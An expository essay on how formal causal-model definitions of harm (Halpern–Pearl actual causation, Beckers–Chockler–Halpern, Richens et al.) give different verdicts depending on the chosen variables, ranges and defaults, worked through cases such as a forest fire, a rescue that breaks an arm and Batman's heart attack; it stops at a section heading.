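# How formal verdicts of harm depend on the variables in a causal model

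## How a causal model produces a verdict of harm

A formal definition of harm is a set of mathematical conditions for deciding whether an action or event has harmed someone. Philosophers have argued for decades about what harm is, mostly in ordinary language and with short invented stories. In 2022, two groups of researchers published definitions based on causal models. Both groups had automated decisions in mind, because software that picks a drug dose or steers a car has no everyday sense of harm. A causal model is a set of variables, the values each can take, and equations for how each variable's value depends on the others. The new definitions apply to events only as the model represents them, so two people can agree about everything that happened and use the same definition, but still disagree about whether anyone was harmed because they wrote down different models.

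### A forest fire in three variables

*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives a simple example in which an arsonist may drop a lit match in a forest and lightning may strike the same forest. The variable $L$ is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. Similarly, $ML$ is 1 if the arsonist drops the match and 0 if not, and $F$ is 1 if there is a fire and 0 if not. A variable's range is the set of values it may take in the model, and here every range is {0, 1}.

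A structural equation is a rule that gives a variable's value from the values of others. If either a lightning strike or a match is enough by itself to burn the forest, the equation for the fire is $F = \max(L, ML)$. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the disjunctive model. If the forest burns only when both occur, the equation is $F = \min(L, ML)$, which gives the conjunctive model. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse, so a forest fire started by a campfire does not make lightning strike.

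$L$, $ML$ and $F$ are endogenous variables, so the model's equations determine their values. The exogenous variable $U$ represents whatever makes lightning strike or the arsonist act, and its value is set outside the model. $U$ has four possible values, one for each combination of lightning and match. A context assigns a value to each exogenous variable. This determines the values of all the endogenous variables, provided the equations contain no cycles, a restriction that most of this literature adopts. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes, the match falls, and the forest burns in both models.

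An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other variables' equations in place. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for $ML$ with $ML = 0$ and recompute. In the context (1, 1), the disjunctive model still yields a fire because of the lightning, but the conjunctive model yields none.

In the standard notation, a causal model $M$ consists of a signature and one equation for each endogenous variable. The signature lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the range $\mathcal{R}(Y)$ of every variable $Y$. A model and a context $u$ make up a setting, $(M, u)$. $(M,u) \models \varphi$ means that the statement $\varphi$ is true in that setting, and $[X \leftarrow x]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would be true after an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$. For example, in the disjunctive model, $(M,(1,1)) \models [ML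 \leftarrow 0](F=1)$.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causation with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the equations describe the results of all possible interventions, regardless of what actually happened. The equation $F = \max(L, ML)$ holds even on a day with no fire, but whether the match caused a particular fire also depends on what happened that day.

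### From but-for dependence to actual causes

Under but-for dependence, perhaps the most widely used test of causation in accident law, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the event not occurred. When the match and the lightning are both present, the fire depends on each of them in the conjunctive model. In the disjunctive model it depends on neither, because either one would have burnt the forest without the other. Neither therefore counts as a cause under this test, although each was sufficient for the fire.

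The but-for test also fails in cases that philosophers call preemption. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) works through the usual example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was also perfect, so his rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Most people want to call Suzy's throw the cause and not Billy's, yet her throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have shattered without it.

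The repair is to hold some other variables at their actual values and then apply the but-for test. In Halpern and Pass's conditional version of the test, A is a cause of B if, given some further fact C that is actually true, B would not have happened but for A. This conditional test is the core of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which Joseph Halpern published in 2015 as a revision of earlier versions he had developed with Judea Pearl. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines harm using a contrastive form of this definition, which compares what happened with a stated alternative. In this form, $X = x$ rather than $X = x'$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ rather than $\varphi'$ in $(M, u)$ if three conditions hold.

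- AC1. $(M,u) \models (X = x) \wedge \varphi$.
- AC2. There is a set $W$ of endogenous variables, with values $w$, such that $(M,u) \models W = w$ and $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\varphi'$, where $\varphi'$ is incompatible with $\varphi$.
- AC3. $X$ is minimal: no strict subset of the variables in $X$ has values for which AC1 and AC2 hold.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both occurred. AC2 extends the but-for test by allowing some variables to be held fixed. It requires that the outcome would change to $\varphi'$ if $X$ took its alternative value while the variables in $W$ kept their actual values. If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from the cause, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause of a fire.

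The bottle example shows why it matters that other variables can be held at their actual values. Let $ST$ and $BT$ record whether Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ whether Suzy's rock hits, $BH$ whether Billy's rock hits an intact bottle, and $BS$ whether the bottle shatters. The equations are $SH = ST$, $BH = \min(BT, 1 - SH)$ and $BS = \max(SH, BH)$. When both children throw, $BH$ is 0 because Suzy's rock has already broken the bottle. If we hold $BH$ at 0 and set $ST$ to 0, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. The same test fails for Billy's throw, because the shattering would depend on it only if $SH$ were held at 0, and the actual value of $SH$ is 1.

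In the disjunctive model of the forest fire, with lightning and match both present, removing the match alone does not prevent the fire, whether or not one holds the lightning at its actual value. The match alone is therefore not an actual cause. Removing both prevents the fire, and neither removal would have done so alone, so the pair satisfies AC3 and is an actual cause, and the match is part of that cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reach a different answer for the same model because they use the 2005 version of the definition, which also permits holding variables at values they did not have. Under that version, the match and the lightning are each a cause.

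The wording of AC3 has changed too. The conference version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern 2022) tests a smaller set of variables only with values carried over from the larger set, while the 2024 journal version allows any values. The change makes no difference when $X$ is a single variable, as it is in most of the disputed cases about harm.

The modified definition is one candidate among others, and research on actual causality is still active. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), for example, proposes that an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in at least one simplification of the true model. Beckers and his co-authors expect most of what they say about harm to hold under other definitions of causation, and they choose the modified one to make their account specific.

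### Three definitions of harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble". Every account he examined faced serious counterexamples, and he recommended replacing harm with better-behaved concepts. Beckers and colleagues start from his complaint but respond by defining harm formally. Earlier writers had said that harm is something people or events cause, but left "cause" undefined. Many of the counterexamples are old puzzles about causation that could already be resolved with a formal definition of it. Beckers and colleagues also had a practical motive. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and the Commission reported that stakeholders wanted the word defined.

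The account that Bradley thought the most widely discussed, and the one most of this literature argues with, is the counterfactual comparative account. In the wording of Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. Beckers and colleagues translate this into the language of causal models. They give the model an outcome variable $O$ and a utility function $\mathbf{u}$, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person concerned. Then $X = x$ counterfactually harms the person in $(M,u)$ if there are outcomes $o$ and $o'$ and an alternative $x'$ in the range of $X$ such that:

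- C1. $(M,u) \models X = x \wedge O = o$;
- C2. $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x'](O = o')$;
- C3. $\mathbf{u}(O=o) < \mathbf{u}(O=o')$.

The person got $o$, would have got $o'$ under some available alternative, and $o'$ is better. The causal part, C1 and C2, is plain but-for dependence. C2 allows any alternative in the range of $X$, whereas the English phrase "had it not occurred" is vague and could mean the nearest alternative, inaction, or any alternative.

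Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's own definition changes two things. It replaces but-for dependence with actual causation, and it adds a default utility $d$, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Utilities and the default both lie between 0 and 1. They start from a proposal that the philosopher Thomas Bontly made in 2016, on which an event harms someone when it, rather than a contrasting event, causes a worse state of affairs rather than a better one. In their version $X = x$ harms a person in $(M,u)$ if there are an outcome $o$ and an alternative $x'$ such that:

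- H1. $\mathbf{u}(O=o) < d$;
- H2. some outcome $o'$ is better, meaning $\mathbf{u}(O=o') > \mathbf{u}(O=o)$, and by AC1 to AC3 the event $X = x$, contrasted with $X = x'$, is an actual cause of $O = o$, contrasted with $O = o'$.

The harm is strict if, in addition:

- H3. $\mathbf{u}(O=o) \leq \mathbf{u}(O=o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that would have followed from $X = x'$ with nothing else held in place.

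H1 requires the outcome to be worse than the default. H2 requires the event to have caused that outcome rather than a better one. H3 addresses cases in which the better outcome appears only when some other variable is held fixed. If the alternative to the event would actually have led to a worse outcome, the event caused harm but not strict harm. Harm and strict harm rarely differ, because the outcome variable needs at least three values and the actual outcome has to rank between the one that would have followed and the one that appears with other variables held fixed.

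Suppose the bottle's owner has utility 1 if the bottle is whole and 0 if it is broken, and that the default utility is 1. Suzy harmed the owner under H1 and H2. She also strictly harmed the owner, who would have been no worse off without her throw. She did not harm the owner under the counterfactual comparative account, because Billy would have broken the bottle anyway.

In the forest example, the owner's utility is 1 if the trees stand and 0 if they burn, and the default is again 1. In the conjunctive model, the dropped match harmed him under either definition. In the disjunctive model, the match alone did not harm him under either definition, although the match and lightning together did. The arsonist's conduct, the weather and the burnt trees are the same in both models, which differ only in an equation about what would have happened otherwise.

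These definitions return a yes or a no. For a quantity, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, take the utility of the better outcome $o'$ or the default, whichever is lower, and subtract the utility of the actual outcome:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d, \mathbf{u}(o')) - \mathbf{u}(o)\bigr).$$

If several contrasts qualify, the harm is the largest of these amounts. That conference paper covers strict harm only in a footnote, on the ground that H3 rarely matters. It refers readers to the full paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), for the formal definitions of harm and strict harm.

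Richens and colleagues start with quantities. They stay close to the counterfactual comparative account but fix the point of comparison in advance: a default action, written $\bar{a}$, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. The harm of action $a$, in circumstances $x$ and with observed outcome $y$, is

$$h(a,x,y;M) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y;M)\, \max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

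Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the person would have had under the default action, and $U$ is her utility. Harm is the expected shortfall in utility compared with the default. For each outcome $y^*$ that the default action might have produced, the formula takes the shortfall, or zero if the default would have been worse, and weights it by the probability of $y^*$ given what actually happened. A separate quantity, benefit, measures gains. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

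The burnt forest shows how the average works. Suppose the default action is not to drop a match, and lightning had a one in ten chance of striking but nobody saw whether it did. In the disjunctive model, the match starts a fire with or without lightning, so the fire is no evidence that lightning struck. Without the match, the forest would have survived with probability 0.9, so the harm is 0.9. In the conjunctive model, the fire shows that lightning struck, but there would have been no fire without the match, so the harm is 1. Before the match is dropped, the expected harm of dropping it is 0.9 in the disjunctive model but only 0.1 in the conjunctive model, because there the match starts a fire only if lightning also strikes.

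Richens and colleagues build harm into an automated agent's objective by replacing the utility $U$ with $U - \lambda h$. An agent with a positive $\lambda$ gives up some expected utility for a larger cut in expected harm, so errors in the causal model carry over into its actions. They also offer a version of the definition that follows an action's effects only along chosen causal paths. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that counterfactual comparisons of this kind can rank three treatments in a circle, and they prefer to define harm by expected utility alone.

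### What the modeller chooses, and what the world settles

Before applying any of these conditions, someone must choose the model's variables, the values they can take, the equations that connect them, and the default.

Only a model's endogenous variables can be causes in it. Halpern and Hitchcock's fire model takes oxygen and dry wood as given, so in that model neither can have caused the fire or harmed anyone. If a modeller makes oxygen an endogenous variable, the fire depends on it. Halpern and Hitchcock also describe a serious traffic accident that an engineer blames on the design of the road, an educator on poor driver training, a sociologist on the pub beside the highway and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. They think each answer is reasonable, and a modeller can accommodate each by choosing suitable variables. Even a variable that adds no information can change which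 events count as causes. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) compares two logically equivalent models of a faulty doorbell, one of which has an extra variable that only records whether two faults are both present. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, adding this variable removes one of those faults from the actual causes.

Ranges matter because C2 and H2 require an alternative $x'$ from the range of $X$. An option that the modeller left out of that range cannot support a finding of harm, however easy it would have been to take.

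Both groups leave the default to the user. Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general recipe for the default utility, and think their definition should be able to express disagreement about it. Richens and colleagues speak of a "harm query", which is incomplete until the user supplies a causal model, a utility function, a default action and, if wanted, a set of causal paths. The user also chooses the utility function, which normally expresses the preferences of the person who may have been harmed. But Beckers and colleagues would let a parent's preferences replace a child's when the question is whether refusing the child ice cream does harm.

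Modellers have a computational reason to prefer small models. Deciding whether harm occurred is at least as hard as deciding actual causation, which in the worst case is intractable as the number of variables grows. The 2022 version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* played this down, on the expectation that models of harm would have few variables. The 2024 version concedes that there may be many, and suggests that a policymaker abstract the model to a handful of variables before evaluating harm. This is sensible, but someone may drop a variable to save effort when the verdict depended on it.

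According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the modeller selects the variables, and then "*the world* determines which equations among those variables correctly represent the effects of interventions." An experiment could settle, for example, whether a match can burn this forest without lightning. The selection of variables is partly subjective. No list is uniquely correct, though a modeller can have better or worse reasons for hers, and others have proposed rules for judging them. Halpern and Hitchcock infer that judgments of actual causation are also partly subjective, but deny that this makes causation as a whole subjective.

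The objective half of that division is harder to check for harm than for forest fires. One can drop matches in similar woods on clear and stormy days, but nobody can both give a particular patient a drug and withhold it. The definitions of harm depend on how this patient would have fared otherwise, and *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) stresses that such comparisons "are never observable". Richens and colleagues grant that data alone cannot identify the probabilities in their formula, so they assume that the causal model is already known.

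A verdict is model-relative if it is true or false only given a particular causal model. A question is underdetermined if all the facts or evidence that ought to settle it leave it open. A verdict can be model-relative even when the choice of model is not underdetermined. Whether the match harmed the owner of the forest depends on whether the equation uses $\max$ or $\min$, but facts about the forest determine which is correct, and a modeller who picks the wrong equation has made a mistake. With the patient, everyone may agree on the variables, the ranges and the default, and the evidence may still fit several sets of equations, even if one set is true. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest expressing this kind of ignorance as a probability over causal models, which yields a probability that one thing caused another.

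That remedy does not extend to the choice of variables. We could assign a probability to oxygen belonging in the fire model only if some fact about the forest determined whether it belongs, and on Halpern and Hitchcock's view there need be no such fact. Beckers and colleagues agree that one should not, in general, expect a unique "correct" model. If they are right, knowing all the equations will not settle a dispute about harm that depends on the choice of variables, unless there are grounds other than the facts of the case for preferring one model.

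## A rescue that breaks an arm: which alternatives the model allows

In a case from a 1999 paper by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river. Veronica grabs her arm and drags her out, but the arm breaks. Beckers and colleagues ask whether the rescue harmed Betty. Their answer depends on whether the range of a single action variable in the model includes a rescue that doesn't break her arm.

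### The rescue with two options and with three

Let $P$ be what Veronica does and $O$ what happens to Betty. In the two-option model, $P$ is 0 if Veronica does nothing and 1 if she pulls Betty out and breaks her arm. $O$ is 0 if Betty drowns and 1 if she survives, so the equation is $O = P$. In the actual case, both are 1. For illustration, drowning has a utility of 0 and survival with a broken arm has a utility of 0.9.

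H1 holds if the default is above 0.9. But the only alternative in the range is $P = 0$, under which Betty drowns, so H2 fails and the rescue did not harm her. This verdict does not depend on the default or the exact numbers, provided that drowning is worse than surviving. The counterfactual comparative account gives the same verdict, because C3 fails for the same reason.

The three-option model adds $P = 2$, a rescue that leaves the arm intact, and a matching outcome $O = 2$ with utility 1. The equation is still $O = P$. Suppose the default is 1, the utility of surviving unhurt, and contrast $P = 1$ with $P = 2$:

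- H1 holds, because 0.9 is less than 1.
- AC1 holds, because Veronica did pull Betty out and Betty did survive with a broken arm.
- AC2 holds with $W$ empty, because setting $P$ to 2 makes $O$ equal 2.
- AC3 holds, because the cause is a single variable.
- H2 therefore holds, since $O = 2$ is better for Betty than $O = 1$.
- H3 holds too, because Betty would have been no worse off under $P = 2$.

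The rescue now strictly harmed Betty. But if the default is 0, the utility of drowning, H1 fails and the rescue no longer counts as harm, even though a better rescue is still in the range. Beckers and colleagues find this low default quite defensible, since a drowning person would presumably care only about getting out alive. With these numbers, the rescue counts as harm exactly when the default is above 0.9. The counterfactual comparative account has no default, so adding the better rescue is enough by itself to produce harm.

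According to Beckers and colleagues, Shiffrin finds harm in this case because Veronica could have avoided the break, but Shiffrin's reason may be different. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, classes Shiffrin's view as non-comparative, meaning that harm consists in a bad state rather than in a comparison with some other state. On that reading, the broken arm is a harm in both models, whatever the range of $P$.

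### Any alternative, or only the closest

Beckers and colleagues take a second case from the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. The Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. Otherwise he would have sprayed both eyes, but he could also have left Batman alone. The variable $TG$ is the number of eyes he sprays, with range {0, 1, 2}, and the outcome $O$ equals $TG$. Outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the default utility is 1.

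H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. Contrasting one eye with neither satisfies H2 and H3, so the Joker strictly harmed Batman. The contrast with both eyes fails H2, but one contrast that satisfies both conditions is enough.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg read the counterfactual comparative account differently, comparing the act only with its closest alternative, which here is what the Joker would have done instead. He would have sprayed both eyes, so on this reading spraying one eye did no harm. They present that result as an objection to the account. Beckers and colleagues reply that nobody has specified the notion of closeness, and a causal model of this sort doesn't specify it either. Its equations give the outcome for each value of $TG$, but they don't rank the values by how likely the Joker was to choose them. A modeller who wants to use the closest alternative has to add that ranking.

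A more basic reason to avoid comparing an act with the closest possible world is that this can count cruel acts as benefits. The closest world is the one most like ours in which the act does not happen. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, discusses Alastair Norcross's example of a furious basketball coach who chokes a philosopher. The coach has learnt some anger management, and without it he would have dismembered his victim. In the closest world without the choking, the coach dismembers the philosopher, so the choking counts as a benefit. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, rejects Norcross's own theory of harm but accepts this criticism and generalises it. On this comparison, the more malevolent a person is, the more of his cruel acts count as benefits.

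Even if any alternative counts, the verdict still depends on the model. If a modeller gives $TG$ only the values 1 and 2, H2 fails and the Joker did no harm. The range of an action also depends on how the modeller divides behaviour into actions, as another case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg shows. Barney, who has a painful disease, takes pill A on Monday and declines pill B on Tuesday, and he is partly cured. Both pills together would have cured him completely, and without pill A nothing would have helped.

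Beckers and colleagues use one yes-or-no variable for each pill and set the default at a complete cure. The only alternative to taking pill A is not taking it, which is worse, so taking pill A did not harm Barney. In the same model, declining pill B did harm him. If a single variable with four values (neither pill, only A, only B, and both) replaces these two, the pills and their effects stay the same, but the act becomes "taking only pill A". The alternatives now include "taking both", so H2 holds and the act harmed him.

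### Adding an option can create harm but never remove it

These cases suggest a general rule that follows from the definition. Take a model $M$ with a single action variable $X$, and let $M'$ be the same model with one extra value $x^*$ in the range of $X$. The outcome variable may also need a new value, as it did for Betty. Everything else stays the same: the context, the actual action, the default, the utilities of the old outcomes, and what the equations give for every old value of $X$.

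Suppose that $X = x$ harmed someone in $M$. H1 still holds in $M'$ because the default and the utility of the actual outcome haven't changed. H2 held in $M$ because of some alternative $x'$, perhaps with other variables $W$ held at their actual values. The same $x'$ and $W$ exist in $M'$ and lead to the same better outcome, so H2 still holds. AC3 holds automatically because $X$ is a single variable. The harm therefore remains, and strict harm remains strict because H3 depends only on the outcome of the same $x'$. Adding $x^*$ can also produce a new verdict of harm, because $x^*$ can lead to a better outcome that no old value led to, as $P = 2$ did for Betty.

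The counterfactual comparative account in the form C1 to C3 behaves the same way, because C2 also requires only that some alternative exist. A new option can likewise raise but not lower the amount of harm under Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's quantitative measure, which uses the largest qualifying contrast. For Betty, the amount rises from 0 to 0.1 when the default is 1.

The words "everything else" matter because rescaling utilities can change the verdict. Beckers and colleagues scale utilities so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. Suppose a modeller rescales whenever a new outcome enters the model. With only "one eye" and "neither eye" available to the Joker, their utilities would be 0 and 1, and a default of 0.4 gives harm. Adding "both eyes" at the bottom of the scale might raise "one eye" to 0.5. If the modeller leaves the default at 0.4, H1 fails and the verdict changes to no harm,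 but only because the default has moved relative to the old outcomes.

The restriction to a single variable also matters, at least under the 2024 wording of AC3. In the disjunctive model of the forest fire, the lightning and the match together harmed the owner, and neither did so alone. Suppose the arsonist could also have dug a firebreak that would have stopped the fire whatever its source. Adding that option to the variable's range makes dropping the match a but-for cause by itself. The pair is then no longer minimal, so the match alone counts as harming the owner. The 2022 wording tests the match only with the alternative value it had in the original pair, so the pair still counts as the cause.

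The other two ways of choosing a comparison do not follow this rule. Under the closest-alternative reading, adding an option can remove harm. If the Joker could only spray one of Batman's eyes or neither, the closest alternative to spraying one is spraying neither, so he harmed Batman. If he could also spray both and was inclined to, the closest alternative is spraying both, so he did not harm Batman by spraying one.

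The formula of Richens and colleagues compares the chosen action only with a default action, so adding a third option, such as a second treatment, doesn't change the harm of the first as long as the default stays fixed. If the default for Veronica is to do nothing, her rescue has a harm of 0 in both models. The verdict changes only if someone makes the clean rescue the default, and the harm is then 0.1.

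Under H2, then, anyone accused of harm has a reason to keep the range of alternatives small, and the accuser has a reason to enlarge it. For example, a driver enlarges the range when he complains that his self-driving car should have alerted him. Listing worse things the accused might have done is no defence if the range already includes a good enough alternative.

### Making the comparison part of the claim

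Some philosophers accept that harm depends on the chosen alternative and build that alternative into the meaning of a harm claim. For Northcott, someone suffers harm when an event $c$ rather than a contrast $c^*$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$, and $e$ leaves her worse off than $e^*$ would have. Sipping hemlock rather than wine harmed Socrates, but sipping it rather than guzzling it did not. The same event can therefore both harm and not harm the same person, and Northcott denies that there is any fact of the matter apart from a choice of contrasts. Once someone specifies the contrasts, the answer is as objective as the counterfactuals involved.

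On this view the two models of Betty's rescue do not conflict. The way Veronica pulled her out harmed her compared with a gentler rescue, but not compared with leaving her. Under H2, an act counts as harm if any contrast in the range makes it harmful, and the verdict does not specify which contrast that was. The range therefore determines which alternatives count, whereas Northcott leaves that to the context of the question.

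Norcross's contextualism is close to this. On his account, an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. He imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. It can be true to say that the will harmed him in a conversation about his plans for the whole estate, and that it benefited him in a conversation about his failings as a son. Norcross concludes that there are no fundamental moral facts of the form "act A harms person X", only facts about which acts leave X better or worse off than which others.

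Eggleston objects that this makes the truth about harm depend on things that have nothing to do with the act. A speaker could correctly say, "Yesterday I knew all the facts and spoke truly when I called the act a harming, but it was not a harming." To judge yesterday's claim, a listener would have to know what else people were talking about. And ordinary speakers would all have failed to notice that "harm" works in a similar way to "I" and "here", though they use those words without trouble.

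Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, answers that the odd report depends on an ambiguity. Someone who has travelled since yesterday can truly say that she said "it happened here" yesterday, that the sentence was true, and that it did not happen here. He adds that people once took the standards for "polite" and "sacrilegious" to be universal, and many now accept that they vary with context. Since philosophers disagree so widely about harm, any account implies that many people misunderstand the word. He thinks the verdict would be the same in most conversations anyway, since nobody needs to know much about the context to agree that a poke in the eye with a sharp stick did harm.

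That reply deals fairly well with the linguistic complaint. Eggleston's button case raises a harder one about what happens when the options change. In Norcross's original version, a victim will suffer agony unless an agent presses one of 100 buttons. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it altogether. The agent presses 99. Norcross says she harmed the victim. Eggleston says she benefited him slightly, because doing nothing would have been worse, though he agrees her choice was monstrous. He then adds eleven buttons, ten of which cause even more pain than doing nothing. If these extra buttons changed the appropriate alternative, pressing 99 could turn from a harm into a benefit, and Eggleston thinks verdicts about harm should be more stable than that.

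Norcross replies that in almost any conversation the comparison would still be with button 0, which is just as easy to press, so the verdict would not change. The definition of Beckers and colleagues gives the same result without appealing to conversation. With freedom from pain as the default, pressing 99 harmed the victim because button 0 is in the range, and adding worse buttons doesn't change this. The verdict is just as stable with inaction as a fixed default action, but it is Eggleston's verdict, so stability under worse options doesn't decide between the two defaults.

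Norcross also replies that even if pressing 99 was a benefit, that fact doesn't help us judge the choice, since we already know that it was nearly the worst one available. He adds that Eggleston defends two readings of "if she had not acted", one on which the agent is present but does nothing and one on which she is absent. If a bystander would have pressed button 0 in her absence, then pressing 99 was a benefit compared with her doing nothing but a harm compared with her being absent. A modeller who takes "no action" as the default therefore still has to specify which of these situations it refers to.

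### What makes an alternative available

None of this determines which alternatives belong in the range, which is partly a factual question. Beckers and colleagues allow that reasonable people might disagree about whether Veronica could have saved Betty without breaking her arm. They quote the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, who says it seems possible to rescue a drowning person without doing so. That is surely possible in general, but the model concerns this particular rescue, and the answer depends on the current, Veronica's strength and the time she had.

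In Northcott's example, the facts of the story do determine which alternative to compare with. An assassin's captain shouts "fire!", which prompts the shot but also warns the victim, who ducks and survives. In one version, the captain and the assassin have lost sight of each other in a crowd that is carrying the victim to safety, so the only alternative to shouting was to give no signal, and the victim would have escaped anyway. In another, the captain could have given a silent signal with his finger and was about to, and compared with that, the shout saved the victim's life.

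But not every possible alternative should count. Northcott considers someone who is happy in one country but would have been happier in another, and notes that almost everyone is worse off than in some imaginable world without ageing or disease. He declines to say in advance which alternatives are realistic, because he thinks this varies with context. Beckers and colleagues can block many such comparisons by setting a modest default, but their discussion of surgery shows that a default cannot block them all. For some diseases an operation gives only temporary relief, and they want to say that a successful one did not harm the patient, even with good health as the default. H2 gives this verdict only if the range includes no permanent cure. It is easy to defend leaving out a cure that nobody has invented, but harder if the cure is an existing drug that the hospital cannot afford.

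Norms may help identify the relevant alternative in some cases. When a friend forgets to water your plants, Northcott says, we compare this with his watering them, and we don't blame the Queen for failing to do so. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, doubts that norms can determine in general which alternatives are relevant. If most firefighters are too lazy to rescue everyone from a burning building, a full rescue is still a relevant alternative. A gang's rules don't determine relevance either, and an analysis of moral judgments that relied on moral norms would be circular. Mentioning an option is also not enough to make it relevant. If a defence lawyer points out that his client could have killed five people, that doesn't make killing three a good deed.

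Sinnott-Armstrong proposes that we stop calling alternatives appropriate and name the contrast instead. For example, saving nine people instead of eight was good, but saving nine instead of ten was bad. Norcross thinks their positions are very close, but he keeps the word "appropriate" because shared expectations often help determine what a speaker means. In Betty's case, naming the contrast removes the disagreement about whether the rescue harmed her. But it doesn't give the single yes or no that a rule against causing harm requires.

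Hanna offers a rule that gives a single answer. For free acts, he compares what happened with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that type, where the type is determined by the agent's most fundamental intention. The coach intended to hurt the philosopher, and choking and dismembering were two ways of doing so. Hanna therefore compares the choking with a world in which the coach does not try to hurt the philosopher at all, and the choking counts as harmful overall. If rage had left the coach so little control that choking the philosopher was the only way to stop himself doing worse, Hanna would accept that the choking was a benefit.

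Under the same rule, the Joker harms Batman in the tear gas case, because he was free not to attack. In the river case, the rule compares Veronica's act with her not attempting a rescue, so she did Betty no overall harm. Hanna could still call the rescue harmful in one respect, as he does with invasive life-saving surgery. But the overall verdict would be the same if Veronica had been careless and could easily have grabbed Betty more safely, because the rule excludes a gentler rescue from the comparison as an act of the same type.

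## A heart attack before a cannonball: adding intermediate events and choosing paths

The two models of Betty's rescue had the same variables but allowed them different values. A modeller can also add variables, often for events that come between an action and its outcome. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. Intuitively, the heart attack harmed him, but the counterfactual comparative account implies that it did not, because he would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues accept the intuition, but their definition agrees with it only if the model includes a variable for whether the cannonball kills Batman, an event that never happened.

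### Batman's death in three variables and in five

Let $H$ be 1 if Batman has a heart attack, $C$ be 1 if the cannonball hits him, and $D$ be 1 if he dies. In the coarse model these are the only endogenous variables, and $D = \max(H, C)$. In the actual context all three are 1. $D$ is the outcome variable. Its utility is 1 if Batman lives and 0 if he dies, and the default utility is 1.

If we set $H$ to 0, the ball still makes $D$ equal 1. The only other variable AC2 lets us hold fixed is $C$, and only at its actual value of 1, so Batman still dies. The heart attack alone is therefore not an actual cause of the death, so H2 fails and the heart attack did no harm. The heart attack and the cannonball together are an actual cause, like the match and the lightning in the disjunctive model of the forest fire, and together they harmed him. Swapping $H$ and $C$ does not change the equation, so the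 model would be the same if the ball had struck first.

Beckers and colleagues then add two variables. $S$ is 1 if Batman's heart stops, and $K$ is 1 if the cannonball kills him. The equations are $S = H$, $K = \min(C, 1 - S)$ and $D = \max(S, K)$, so the ball kills him only if it hits him while his heart is still beating.

| | $H$ | $C$ | $S$ | $K$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
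| No heart attack, nothing held | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, $K$ held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The actual value of $K$ is 0, because the ball reached a man who was already dead. AC2 therefore permits holding $K$ at 0, and in the last row Batman lives. The heart attack is now an actual cause of his death, and H1 and H2 both hold. H3 also holds, because without the heart attack and with nothing held fixed he would have been no worse off, so the heart attack strictly harmed him. The coarse model does not allow this comparison, because it has a variable for whether the ball hit him, which it did, but none for whether it killed him.

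The cannonball is no longer part of the explanation. Setting $C$ to 0 never saves Batman, whichever other variables are held fixed, and the pair of heart attack and cannonball now fails AC3 because the heart attack is enough by itself.

By Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's quantitative measure, the heart attack does 0 harm in the coarse model and 1 in the finer one. A harm of 1 is the whole value of being alive, although Batman would have lived only one millisecond longer without the heart attack. The harm is this large because the measure uses the better outcome in the last row, where he also survives the cannonball.

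Beckers and colleagues mention time-stamped variables as another way to record the order of events. If the outcome is the time of death, it again depends on the heart attack in the ordinary but-for sense, because without the heart attack Batman would have died slightly later. Even under the counterfactual comparative account, the heart attack then harms Batman very slightly, provided that a millisecond of life is worth something.

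One of their military examples has the same structure. A drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees, whom a nearby rebel group was about to kill. A modeller who records only the bombing, the rebels' readiness to attack and the deaths will conclude that the bombing alone did no harm. Adding a variable for whether the rebels killed anyone reverses that conclusion.

### What an added variable has to stand for

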